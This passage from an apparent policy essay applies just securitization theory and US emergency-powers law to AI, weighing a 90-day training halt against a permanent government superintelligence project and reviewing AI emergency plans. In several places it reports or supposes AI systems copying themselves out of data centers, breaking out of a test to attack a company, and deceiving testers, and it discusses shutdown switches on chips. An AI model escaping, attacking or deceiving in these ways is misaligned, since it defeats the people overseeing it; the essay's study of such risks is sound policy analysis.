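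Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, worries, by contrast, that when judges approve a harsh measure during a crisis, they set a precedent that later governments use in calmer times. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposes that officials who believe they must break the law should do so openly and then ask the public to ratify what they did. The public might agree by reelecting them or passing a law to protect them, or it might refuse and put them on trial. Abraham Lincoln did something like this in 1861, when he enlarged the army without authority from Congress, reported it, and won its approval afterwards. Officials who cannot count on forgiveness should break the law only when they think a great deal is at stake.

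Gross's proposal would work well for the halt. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, Congress could compensate the company and punish whoever gave the order. But ratification is meaningful only if the public can still refuse it. Once the exclusive project had produced a superintelligence, legislators would be voting on whether to punish people they could no longer stop. Yudkowsky's pivotal act has the same problem.

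### Floyd's eleven criteria

Floyd thinks Wæver's general preference for desecuritization helps little when a threat is real. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), she instead adapts just war theory, the centuries-old thinking on when a war is permissible and how soldiers must fight it. She hopes the public will use her criteria to hold officials to account, much as many voters used just war ideas to question the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

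Floyd's criteria apply only to measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable, usually because of the harm or violence involved. If Congress had already passed a law allowing regulators to stop a training run after such an incident, the halt would be ordinary regulation, like grounding a type of aircraft after a crash, and the criteria wouldn't apply. Because no such law exists in the example, the halt has to pass her test.

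Floyd, Loader and colleagues (2022), in *The morality of security*, a symposium about the book, set out all the criteria. To start emergency measures, five conditions must hold:

1. An objective existential threat endangers the survival or essential character of people, a political or social order, an ecosystem or a species, with a sufficiently high probability.
2. The referent object is morally justifiable. People always are. A state or an ecosystem qualifies only if it serves basic human needs, and a state must also respect the needs of outsiders.
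3. Those who act sincerely intend to protect the referent object they have named.
4. The expected good is greater than the expected harm, counting only the good of removing the threat.
5. Emergency measures have a better chance of removing the threat than less harmful alternatives do.

Three more govern how officials carry out the measures:

6. The measures are appropriate and aim only at the threat that prompted them.
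7. They are likely to be effective, aim to cause the least overall harm possible, and do less harm to the referent object than abandoning them would.
8. Officials respect a limited set of relevant human rights.

The last three say when and how the measures must end:

9. They end once officials have neutralized the threat and any related new ones. Measures that were unjust from the start must end immediately.
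10. Officials should ideally announce the end in public, and stop both the measures and the security language at once.
11. Officials try to repair the damage, so that the emergency does not start again or provoke a new one.

Floyd does not require certainty to call a threat "objective". In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of a later book, she explains that only hindsight could supply all the facts, so a decision has to rest on the evidence available at the time. She blames officials whose evidence fails to approximate the facts. A threat can also be existential without being deadly. A democracy faces an existential threat if a group inside it tries to turn it into a dictatorship, even though its people and territory would remain. The exclusive project could therefore create one existential threat while responding to another.

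Floyd also counts threats with no enemy behind them, including natural disasters and harm that people cause through ignorance or neglect. A misaligned AI could therefore qualify whether we think of it as an enemy or as the result of its developers' carelessness.

Floyd leaves out two of just war theory's usual requirements. One is legitimate authority, the rule that only certain bodies, traditionally states, may go to war. She follows the Copenhagen School in allowing that groups other than states can securitize, and a people threatened by its own government could hardly ask that government for permission to resist. She thinks the rules about justifiable referents and sincere intentions already stop leaders from declaring emergencies mainly for their own benefit.

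The other omission is a requirement that emergency action be a last resort. Meeting the first five criteria permits emergency action but doesn't require it, and Floyd thinks people may defend themselves once the evidence suggests that this is their best option. They don't have to try everything else first, and the fifth criterion already requires them to compare their options.

### When emergency action becomes a duty

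*The Duty to Secure* (2024) also uses the idea of last resort, which writers on war use to restrain governments. Floyd instead uses it to identify the point at which a government is obliged to take emergency measures.

In an earlier article, *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*, Floyd (2019) argues that the duty to take emergency action begins when officials have tried the plausible alternatives at least once and those have failed. She rejects the literal meaning of last resort, that nothing else is left to try. Someone could almost always hold one more meeting with an enemy, so the duty would hardly ever arise, yet she thinks a plague that threatened all of humanity would clearly create one. She also rejects the weakest meaning, that emergency action merely looks like the best option, because a government would then have to do serious harm if its emergency plan had a 51%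 chance of working and an ordinary policy had 49%.

Trying an alternative provides better evidence than predicting its effects, and it may solve part of the problem. Floyd says officials should give the alternative enough time to fail, but not so much that people are in danger unnecessarily. In a dengue outbreak, they might know within days or weeks whether public advice and free mosquito nets are working. For climate policy, finding out could take 18 months or more. Officials can skip the trial if they already have enough evidence that alternatives won't work, as when ballistic missiles are on the way. *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, the next chapter, adds that the duty to take emergency measures derives from an earlier duty to deal with the threat by ordinary political means.

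Supporters of the urgency argument will say that superintelligence is like the missile because there would be no chance to correct a failure of ordinary regulation. If they are right, Floyd's exception applies, but it requires evidence that the alternatives are unworkable. Governments have barely tried the alternatives for AI, and the main American commitments of 2026 were voluntary. Officials considering the halt could ask the company to stop the run voluntarily and would have an answer within hours. If it refused and the danger was serious, they might well have a duty to order the halt. There is no comparable case for a duty to begin the exclusive project while binding safety rules, outside inspection and a treaty all remain untested.

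Even a duty to act would not loosen the rules of conduct. Floyd says torture in a true last resort may be easier to excuse but is still wrong.

### Testing the two measures

The table applies each criterion to both measures. The last column shows whether people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe would also have to disagree about the result.

| Criterion | 90-day halt | Exclusive project | Does the chance of catastrophe decide it? |
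|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objective existential threat | Passes if the incident reveals a serious danger | Passes if future systems pose one | Yes, for both |
| 2. Justifiable referent object | Passes; it protects people | Passes for humanity; doubtful for a nation that would leave others defenseless | No |
| 3. Sincere intention | Probably passes; officials gain little | Doubtful; officials gain enormous power | No |
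| 4. Proportionality | Passes at very low estimates | Passes only at fairly high ones | Mainly for the project |
| 5. Better prospects than milder alternatives | Passes if the company won't stop voluntarily | Unproven against licensing or a ban | No |
| 6. Aimed only at the threat | Passes; it affects one run | Fails if officials also use the AI for other ends | No |
| 7. Effective and least harmful | Passes if inspectors need the time | Fails unless milder plans do much worse | Sometimes, for the project |
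| 8. Respect for human rights | Passes | Depends on how officials enforce secrecy and the ban | No |
| 9. Ends with the threat | Passes if officials lift it early once they fix the fault | Fails; it is permanent by design | No |
| 10. Public ending | Passes if officials announce it | Fails; nobody plans to end it | No |
| 11. Repair | Officials can publish their findings and compensate the company | Unlikely once the public cannot demand it | No |

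The experts' disagreement matters most when deciding whether a threat exists. Floyd gives no figure for a "sufficiently high probability", so someone who puts the danger at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.1% could apply the same criterion and reach opposite results. The halt has an advantage over the exclusive project here because its evidence concerns one system and one event, which inspectors can examine, while the evidence for the project has to cover systems that nobody has built yet. Even so, evidence that a model copied itself would not show that it could kill everyone.

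If the halt costs the company $2 billion and preventing one death is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the cost is equivalent to 200 deaths. The world has about eight billion people, so the halt is proportionate if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 40 million. A critic could object that the halt might postpone a superintelligence able to prevent all ordinary deaths, but one paused run is very unlikely to delay the whole field by three months while other companies keep working. If it did, Bostrom's figure of 170,000 ordinary deaths a day implies about 15 million deaths over the 90 days, and the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points to be proportionate.

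Under Floyd's theory, an official who thinks the danger is one in 10,000 could find the halt well worth its cost and still have to reject it, because the threat is not probable enough to meet the first criterion. Floyd holds that no other criterion can be satisfied until there is a real threat to a justifiable referent object. That makes sense for measures that kill or imprison people, but it is too strict for a brief interruption to one company's work. Passing a law in advance would solve the problem, because ordinary regulation doesn't have to meet Floyd's test. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes without having to show that it threatened the nation's survival.

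The exclusive project carries risks as well as a financial cost. Suppose it would halve the risk of catastrophe but add a 4% chance of permanent tyranny, and that tyranny is as bad as extinction. By the earlier comparison of q with r × p, the project is proportionate only if p, the chance of catastrophe without it, is above 8%. It is proportionate under Amodei's range of 10–25% but not under an estimate of 5%, so here the result does depend on which expert estimate is used.

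The size of the danger matters much less once there is an alternative. Suppose that licensing private laboratories under outside inspection would also remove half of the risk, with only a 1% chance of tyranny. The exclusive project would then be no more likely to succeed than the milder plan, so it would fail Floyd's fifth criterion however great the danger. If licensing would remove only 45% of the risk, the project would pass, because Floyd compares only the chances of success. But choosing the project over licensing would raise the chance of tyranny by three percentage points to remove another twentieth of the risk of catastrophe. That is worthwhile only if p is above 60%, which is far higher than Amodei's estimate.

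Floyd's fifth criterion accepts such slim margins as grounds for permission, although she rejects them as grounds for a duty. The requirement to aim for the least overall harm partly compensates for this, but it governs how officials carry out emergency measures rather than whether they start them. It would be better to apply it to that decision too.

Making the project permanent is a problem however likely the catastrophe is. Supporters could answer that the danger will last as long as the technology does, and Floyd does allow measures to continue against related new threats. But to set up a permanent project, officials would have to know today that no future safety method or treaty could ever make it unnecessary.

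### Floyd's critics

Ian Loader, a criminologist, doubts that anyone will apply the criteria when they are needed. He compares securitization to a moral panic, a wave of public alarm about something like youth crime. People in a moral panic rarely call it one, and he expects officials to deny that they are securitizing anything or to say there is no time to apply the criteria. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic supports both predictions, because officials treated the order as a matter of export control and issued it without interagency review.

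Floyd replies that securitizing is a more conscious activity than panicking, and that many emergencies leave some time to think. In Britain in 2020, two weeks passed between the prime minister first asking people with Covid symptoms to stay at home and the lockdown becoming law. The example is awkward, because Britain's official Covid inquiry later concluded that locking down a week earlier could have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England. Her better answer comes from the history of just war theory. Governments abuse its language, but they also feel obliged to seek a United Nations mandate for a war or explain why they lack one, and critics can then challenge the explanation. That moral vocabulary took centuries to catch on, however, and people who fear superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long for a new one.

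Loader also complains that Floyd tries to limit emergencies without asking how ordinary politics could cope better with danger, which would make people feel less need for emergencies. Floyd accepts that coping better takes the right institutions. For AI, one such institution would be a law that provided for short halts.

In the master's thesis *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, Nathalie Rataj (2022) criticizes the idea of an objective threat, concentrating on threats that one actor deliberately makes against another. Floyd would identify these threats by examining the adversary's capabilities and comparing its words with its actions. Rataj answers that a frightened state and an aggressive one may buy the same weapons and make the same speeches, and that outsiders can seldom measure an adversary's strength. Two states that only want to be safe can frighten each other into an arms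 race, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. Rataj asks how much certainty is enough and who should judge.

Her criticism is strongest against the version of the exclusive project that aims to beat China, because preparing to defend against a rival's superintelligence may look exactly like preparing to attack. It may also apply to AI systems, since comparing what a deceptive model says with what it does during testing would reveal nothing. In the halt example, though, inspectors can establish that the model copied itself and that the company failed to prevent it, even if they don't know what the model intended.

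Floyd had already conceded that the evidence can mislead, and she excuses officials who act on good evidence that turns out to be wrong. *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* argues that when people dispute whether ordinary politics has had long enough to work, the government should decide by publicly adding up the evidence and asking what a reasonable person would conclude. That would expose a weak case to criticism, but the government would still be judging itself.

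Paul Roe, who supervised Rataj's thesis, thinks Floyd misidentifies what makes an issue exceptional. He argues that the Copenhagen School judges this by how people decide on the issue, with speed and silence replacing debate, while Floyd looks at how harmful the resulting measures are. But a legislature can debate a harsh law for months and still pass it, so Roe wonders whether she has written a theory of just harm instead. He also says that security can mean eliminating, managing or transforming a danger. For example, police can jail burglars, homeowners can install alarms, or a city can help young people find work.

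Floyd replies that normal politics can cause harm too, but it does so without first declaring a threat. She also doubts that anyone can separate process from outcome so neatly, since handing power to a small elite is itself an outcome. These points are fair but incomplete. The Sanders bill combines a declared threat, an open debate in Congress and prison terms of up to 20 years, while the letter that took Fable offline involved no prison terms and almost no debate. Deciding when deliberation may be overridden requires distinguishing these cases, and none of Floyd's eleven criteria covers whether anyone deliberated.

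Fiona de Londras, a legal scholar, discusses permanent measures that never look exceptional. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council required every member state to change its criminal law to stop terrorist financing. New committees and offices followed, some with time-limited mandates that the UN always renews. De Londras thinks Floyd's theory must either treat all this as ordinary politics or ignore it, and she finds both unsatisfactory. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted could also become permanent without ever looking exceptional.

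Floyd largely agrees. She explains that she began with the most harmful measures because they are the hardest to justify. She accepts that routine security management needs its own ethics, which she suggests should give more weight to fair procedure, including the audience's consent.

Brown (2025), in *The duty to secure and the Just war*, calls her work original but thinks her analytical approach to just war theory limits how far her ideas apply.

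### Who may decide for everyone

Floyd's strongest reason for leaving out legitimate authority is that the people in most danger may lack it. In the same symposium, Jessica Wolfendale applies the theory to Black Americans resisting white supremacy and points out that people now regard slave uprisings as heroic, even though none had official approval or much hope of success. Similarly, if an engineer sees a model copying itself out of a data center, it would be absurd to make the engineer get a mandate before cutting the power.

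She also denies that a government needs its public's consent. In her view, people might object to an emergency measure to help foreigners because they see no duty to help, because they don't care, or because it would burden them too much. She thinks that justice rules out the first two objections, that proportionality already accounts for the burden in the third, and that a majority can be wrong about all of this.

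That reasoning works for the engineer and fairly well for the halt, but not for the exclusive project. Sincere officials can still make mistakes, and people who lived under the project would have no way to replace them. Officials also can't judge proportionality from evidence alone, because it depends partly on how bad they think permanent tyranny is compared with extinction. Reasonable people will disagree about that, and Baciu (2024), in *The Duty to Secure*, a review of the later book, asks from whose perspective a securitization is supposed to be just. A group resisting its oppressors mostly answers such questions for itself, whereas the people running the exclusive project would answer them for eight billion others.

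Floyd's own premises support the same conclusion. She treats autonomy as a basic human need, so she thinks only democratic states are worth defending as states. A permanent authority that ruled everyone without their agreement would deny them the autonomy that makes a state worth defending. It would also soon be managing AI from day to day, and Floyd has accepted that consent should matter more for security of that kind. Her omission of legitimate authority is therefore tenable for resistance and short emergency measures, but not for lasting power over everyone.

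It is harder to say who could grant this authority. Floyd argues in *The Duty to Secure* that the UN Charter amounts to a social contract between the world's people and the Security Council, which gives the Council an overriding duty to act when people have no other protector. But the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, and either might be running the project. Baciu notes that Council members may also disagree about what is just. Most governments have no seat on the Council at any given time, so its approval would be better than none but well short of consent.

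Supporters of the urgency argument can fairly object that waiting for the whole world to agree would be fatal if the danger were weeks away. In that case, a government could order temporary halts under its own authority and renew them if the evidence justified it, without also deciding in those weeks who controls superintelligence forever. A power should need more approval the more people it covers and the longer it lasts, and there will usually be time to seek approval for a permanent one.

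## Can emergency authority over AI be made to end?

A time limit does little if the officials who hold an emergency power can renew it themselves, as Hitler's regime did with the Enabling Act. Constitutional lawyers have designed several ways to give the renewal decision to someone else, and the United States has relied on a few of them since 1976, with disappointing results. An emergency law for AI could be even harder to end, because nobody may be able to tell when the danger is over, and a government with advanced AI may need fewer people to carry out its orders.

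### Devices for ending an emergency

The political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied how Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States governed during crises, and ended *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) with eleven rules for emergency powers. He thought democracies sometimes needed such powers to survive, and he expected atomic weapons to make their use more common.

Under Rossiter's rules, a government may use emergency powers only when they are necessary to save the constitutional order. Its leaders must stay within the law, do no more than the crisis requires and answer afterwards for what they did. The government should also specify at the outset how its emergency powers will end, make no permanent changes, give up the powers when the crisis ends and restore the old system as fully as it can. Most usefully, Rossiter wanted someone other than the people who hold emergency powers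 to decide when the emergency begins and ends.

A leader can ignore these standards. An expiry date is more practical because supporters must organize a majority to continue the emergency, rather than opponents having to organize one to stop it. But legislators can get used to voting for renewal. Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948 and has never ended it, although its parliament now has to renew the declaration every year. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how renewal there became routine. It attributes this to an "exit problem", in which constitutions set out in detail who can declare an emergency and how, but include much less about ending one.

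Courts can help by asking whether an emergency exists, or whether the law allows the particular measure the government has taken. Judges are usually more comfortable with the second question, because it is about the meaning of a statute and doesn't require them to second-guess a president about a threat.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to stop renewal from becoming routine. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he would let the president act alone for a week or two, until the legislature could meet. After that, each renewal would last about two months and need a larger majority than the one before. In the US Senate, with 100 members, the votes would work out as follows:

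| Period | Approval needed | Senators needed to continue | Senators able to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | 0 | None; the president acts alone |
| Next two months | Majority | 51 | 50 |
| Months three and four | 60% | 60 | 41 |
| Months five and six | 70% | 70 | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 80 | 21 |

An emergency lasting a year would need six votes, with 80% support required in the last three. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, which requires a majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

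Ackerman sets the first threshold low because a high one would achieve little at the start of an emergency. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized military force with only one vote against. The later, higher thresholds rely on fear fading and opposition recovering. They also prevent a president from extending an emergency for long with one party's votes.

If the law counts only votes cast, rather than all members, a leader can raise the percentage in favor by arresting the opposition. The Enabling Act won 444 of the 538 votes cast, or 83%, enough to pass even Ackerman's highest threshold. But that was only 69% of the Reichstag's 647 seats.

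Ackerman was planning for the aftermath of a terrorist attack, when he thought a government needed to reassure the public and prevent a second strike. He did not think terrorists usually threatened the state's existence, and in *This Is Not a War* (Ackerman, 2004) he argued that fighting them was not a war. For AI, his thresholds could give too much power to a minority, because a company that wanted to resume dangerous training would need to win over only 21 senators.

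### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933, and that about 470 laws gave presidents extra powers during an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The act required presidents to declare each emergency formally, name the laws they intended to use and renew the declaration every year. It also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end the emergency, which a simple majority in both houses could do without the president's signature. Dayton, in *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system*, describes this as a clear framework that gave presidents room to act and Congress a way to restrain them.

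The framework lasted seven years. In *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overrule the executive by a vote that bypassed the president. To end an emergency against the president's wishes, Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. A president with 34 loyal senators can therefore keep an emergency going indefinitely. Under Ackerman's plan, a president would need the support of 80 senators to continue an emergency after six months.

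Congress has never ended a national emergency over a president's objection. It voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. The ACLU's *It's Past Time Congress Reined in the President's Emergency Powers* cites those attempts as evidence that the law on emergencies does not work. Congress was able to end the Covid emergency in 2023 because President Biden signed the resolution. He had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

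Weiser (2026), in *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power*, counts 51 emergencies now in force. The oldest, over Iran, has lasted 47 years. A declaration gives the president access to more than 130 legal powers, including the power to take over communications networks and freeze Americans' bank accounts. Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions that few Americans notice, so the total overstates the problem. But presidents have also used declarations to get around Congress on domestic policy, and Lawfare reports that Trump has done so more often, and on a wider range of issues, than any other recent president.

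Balkinization (2019) points out that when the Supreme Court took away Congress's easiest check on emergency powers, it left judges with more of the work of limiting them. In February 2026, for example, the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president block foreign transactions during an emergency, does not authorize tariffs. The ruling limits what a president can do under the act but not when a president can declare an emergency.

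In Notice & Comment, Chachko defends the recent rulings and suggests a rule for future cases that she calls authority-matching. Under this rule, courts would presume that a broad emergency statute adds no new powers over a subject on which Congress has passed a specific law. This would make a law for halting dangerous AI training more valuable, because a president would find it harder to avoid its expiry date and review by declaring a national emergency instead. No such law exists yet. Civitas Institute argues that the existing emergency statutes give the president no legal basis for vetting AI models before release, but a president might try to use them anyway.

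Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, joins Joshua Braver in calling for new legislation and "strong, nondeferential judicial review" to constrain emergency powers, in a chapter summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). Somin details his proposals in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), a declaration would expire after 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress was in session, unless a new law continued it. Actions under IEEPA could last 30 or 60 days, and courts could review whether the "unusual and extraordinary threat" the act requires actually existed.

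Somin earlier proposed a 30-day limit for all emergency declarations in Reason (2025). The Brennan Center for Justice, which published Weiser's report, still prefers 30 days, followed by one-year extensions if Congress approves them. Somin wrote in *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power* (2026) that the organization is well to his left but that he agrees with most of its recommendations. Similar bills passed their committees overwhelmingly in 2024. But a president can veto a bill limiting presidential power, just as he or she can veto a vote to end an emergency.

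These reforms would leave gaps even if Congress passed them. Modern presidents also claim emergency powers directly from the Constitution, and Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, notes that the Supreme Court has given little guidance on whether such powers exist. A more immediate gap for AI is that the government's actions in 2026 did not depend on a declared emergency. Somin's 14-day limit wouldn't have applied to the Commerce Department's letters about Fable, which relied on export law. An expiry date for AI controls should therefore apply to the power itself, whether or not officials declare an emergency.

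All 50 governors used sweeping emergency powers during the Covid pandemic, and many state legislatures then took some of those powers away. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls these cutbacks a shortsighted overcorrection. The objection is plausible, because legislators who have just lived through one abuse may write rules that don't suit the next disaster.

### Plans for an AI emergency

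Kevin Frazier, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks AI could make emergency rule more common. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), he warned in October that fear of catastrophe might make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before an emergency had happened. Senator Sanders did this in December without legal effect, but a president could use the same precautionary reasoning.

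If the danger is extinction, though, waiting for it to happen is pointless. The solution is to pass the law early and use it only after something specific has gone wrong. Frazier himself favors this kind of preparation. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) examined Cold War provisions that let state legislatures keep governing through a disaster. Thirty-five state constitutions have them, but legislatures have rarely used them and courts have not settled what they mean. He wanted scholars to work out their meaning in a calm period, before an AI attack made the question urgent.

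An event short of a catastrophe can trigger the law. For example, one of OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company. Investigators have much more to check in an incident like that than in a forecast that some future model might do worse.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that uses a new model to automate its research. Tests suggest that the model will soon be able to deceive its makers and hack its way out, and some employees are frightened but don't know whom in government to call. The paper recommends a staffed hotline, regular interviews with employees, and inspectors who work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants. A federal AI unit would forecast dangerous abilities and alert national security officials. The government would also write response plans, with "red lines" that activate them,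 and hold drills. None of the ten recommendations is about ending an emergency, perhaps because these measures would mostly give officials information rather than power.

China has gone further in writing procedures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes guidelines from September 2025 that sort AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. They call on AI service providers to monitor their systems, respond quickly to incidents and assess their own response afterwards. A separate framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has "yellow lines", which call for more oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on development or release. The September guidelines treat recovery as a separate phase, which most American plans do not. But China has no independent court or opposition party that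 could end an emergency the leadership wanted to continue.

Leicht focuses more on who will still be able to object. He worries that once information about AI becomes classified, intelligence agencies will argue that only they know enough to make decisions, and that each decision will strengthen their argument. So he wants civilian agencies to stay involved, because Congress can oversee them more easily. He would also protect whistleblowers, including those whose work involves both AI companies and the military. He likes the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but has no power to regulate airlines.

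Leicht also wants private evaluators to become better at testing AI than the National Security Agency (NSA), which would weaken the case for leaving the job to the NSA. After OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, two independent research groups, Redwood Research and METR, were assigned to investigate. Leicht wants Congress to pass a bill soon, even an imperfect one, because laws written in the middle of a crisis tend to give the executive more power. His example is the PATRIOT Act of 2001. He sets no end date, and he admits that his proposals wouldn't stop a government determined to take control. But they would keep enough informed people outside the executive to argue that an emergency should end.

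*Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) proposes something much more forceful. Its early-warning system would combine mandatory incident reports, independent monitoring and rewards for whistleblowers. If someone independent verified an imminent existential threat and there was no safer alternative, the government could shut down the data centers involved. Because data centers have backup generators, operators would have to be able to switch off equipment on site, and chips would report their location and let the government disable them. An international firewall could cut off a dangerous AI abroad. Courts and Congress would review each shutdown afterwards, and the order would expire automatically.

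| Plan | Trigger | Main powers | Who oversees them | How they end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Red lines set in advance | Interviews, inspections, prepared responses | A federal AI unit and existing agencies | Not among the recommendations |
| Chinese guidelines (Zhang and colleagues) | Incidents at four levels of severity | Monitoring and a fast response, largely by providers | Regulators, with self-assessment by providers | A recovery phase |
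| Leicht | Incidents that need investigating | Demands for evidence; outside testing | Civilian agencies, Congress and private evaluators | No fixed date; depends on continued oversight |
| Wasinger and Yang | A verified, imminent existential threat | Shutting down data centers and chips; blocking foreign AI | An independent body first, then courts and Congress | Automatic expiry after an unspecified time |

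Wasinger and Yang's proposal comes closest to Rossiter's rules, since the government would need outside approval both to start a shutdown and to continue it. An older proposal in The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* lacks this outside check. Directors appointed under a presidential order would report on AI projects, and the order would expire after a year unless those directors identified national security concerns and the secretary of defense reviewed them. The directors would therefore supply the reasons for extending the order that gives them their role. The article adds that Congress could override the order, but since *Chadha* that would usually take a two-thirds vote.

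The last-resort plan has weaknesses too. Wasinger and Yang don't say who the independent body would be, and they would give the design work to a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, which is where Leicht least wants it. Their trigger is also very demanding. Officials could seldom prove within hours that a system threatened extinction, so they might fail to act or learn to describe lesser dangers as existential. A lower threshold would work better for briefly halting one training run, with the extreme powers reserved for extreme cases.

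A bigger worry is that after the order for the first shutdown expired, every advanced chip in the country would still have a switch that the government could use.

### A danger with no clear end

An automatic expiry date partly solves the problem of knowing when the danger has passed. Each time the power is due to expire, the government has to persuade other people that AI is still dangerous enough to justify it, so nobody has to prove that AI has become safe.

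But more frequent votes also create more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a ban on superintelligence is still necessary for ten years, and there is a 1% chance at each renewal vote that Congress lets it lapse. The chance that the ban survives n votes is 0.99ⁿ. With yearly votes, that is about 90%. With votes every two months, as under Ackerman's plan, there would be about 60 votes, and the chance would fall to 55%. If Congress made the mistake 5% of the time, the ban's chance of survival would be 60% with yearly votes and 5% with votes every two months.

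In reality the votes would not be independent, and Congress could restore a lapsed ban, though a company might have finished a dangerous training run by then. Still, requiring frequent renewals by rising majorities suits a danger that should end soon and would be a poor way to maintain a permanent ban.

Long-term controls belong in ordinary law because, as Weiser argues about old emergencies in general, legislatures have had plenty of time to deal with a problem that lasts for generations. By that reasoning, Bostrom's worry about lasting dangers that are cheap to create would be a reason to legislate rather than to stay in an emergency. Rules in an ordinary law might never end either, because a president could also veto a repeal. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* suggests that laws passed in response to a crisis should expire after four or five years. The 2001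 authorization of force has no expiry date, and presidents were still relying on it two decades later.

A five-year term would mean only one or two votes in a decade, so Congress would have few chances to drop a necessary ban by accident. But an unnecessary ban could last nearly five years. That delay is tolerable if the law only limits very large training runs. It would be much worse if the law let officials interrogate researchers or monitor everyone's computers, so those powers should expire sooner.

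A narrow halt, like the earlier 90-day example, easily meets Floyd's rule that measures should end with the threat, because it ends once the company has fixed the fault. But a series of such halts would not remove the general danger from superintelligence. If that danger is as great as supporters of the urgency argument believe, somebody still has to pass a lasting law or negotiate a treaty.

### When a ruler needs fewer people

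Every device so far assumes that officials will stop obeying an order once it expires. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks AI could weaken that assumption. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), he argues that the practical limits on American presidents have mattered more than the legal ones. About three million people work for the executive branch, and they can delay, misread or quietly ignore an order. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened.

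AI could change this, because a president could use it to supervise the whole government at once. In early 2025, Trump's Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model to sort employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs. Rozenshtein imagines a later system, trained on a president's speeches and orders, that checks every government memo against what the president would probably want. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to affect the federal workforce eventually, under this administration or another.

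Rozenshtein also describes how an AI emergency might outlast its cause. In his scenario, a foreign government uses AI to attack the power grid, and within hours the president orders AI systems to monitor all network traffic. The attack ends within 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. The president's own AI might then assess new threats, so the executive would supply the evidence for its own emergency.

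He overstates how rare and temporary emergencies were before AI. The 47-year emergency over Iran began long before anyone had such technology. An AI that can sort emails is also far from being able to run a government. According to a reply in Lawfare, AI could concentrate presidential power, but the main change is likely to come from a single system that gathers information for the president, rather than from many copies that impose the president's views. In either case, a president would depend less on the judgment of people like the soldiers whose hesitation helped to defeat martial law in South Korea.

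Narrow powers do more than expiry dates to help ensure that emergency authority over AI ends. To halt one training run, a government needs inspectors and a company's engineers, and it gains no AI of its own. An exclusive government AI project would give officials both emergency authority and the technology to enforce it without much help. If the law then expired, they might have no practical reason to give up that authority.

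The last-resort plan is somewhere in between. A shutdown that requires operators to switch off the machines gives them a chance to refuse an illegal order. Disabling chips remotely is faster, and it works against a rogue system or a dishonest company, but it removes that chance. Engineers could restore some of the check by splitting control of the switch between separate institutions, or by making disabled chips restart after a few days unless a second institution renews the order. This would help only if the executive couldn't secretly change the chips' software, and outside experts would need to be able to verify that.

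Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI and "law-following AI", systems that refuse to carry out illegal orders. He acknowledges that inspectors can become too close to the agencies they inspect, and that nobody has worked out how to teach a model what following the law requires. He also supports limits of 30 or 60 days on emergency declarations, though he doubts they would survive a veto. Such safeguards will probably be easier to adopt before a president has AI systems that they would restrict.

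### Whether limits would slow the response

Expiry dates and rising majorities don't delay the first response, since they take effect only after the government has acted. Somin's plan would leave a president free to act for at least ten days. Congress can also move quickly when it wants to, as it did in September 2001. If an attack kept Congress from meeting, the law could allow one short extension and let lawmakers vote remotely.

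Getting approval for a shutdown would take time, but perhaps less than finding out about the danger. Zhang and colleagues report that California gives AI developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. If a company in New York took the full 72 hours and a panel of judges then took three more hours to approve a halt, the panel would account for only 4% of the delay, so faster reporting would save far more time than abolishing the panel. A company's own engineers can also switch off a dangerous model without waiting for anyone.

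Drills would make approval faster if the panel takes part. They should also cover the end of an emergency. A government could practice restarting a data center, or what its officials would do if Congress refused to renew an order. Otherwise, officials would have to end a real AI emergency without having practiced.

Preparation can also go wrong if it happens in secret. According to The Fulcrum, presidents already have directives ready to sign for a range of worst-case disasters. These provide the speed that Scarry wanted, but not the public deliberation if the public and most of Congress have never seen them.

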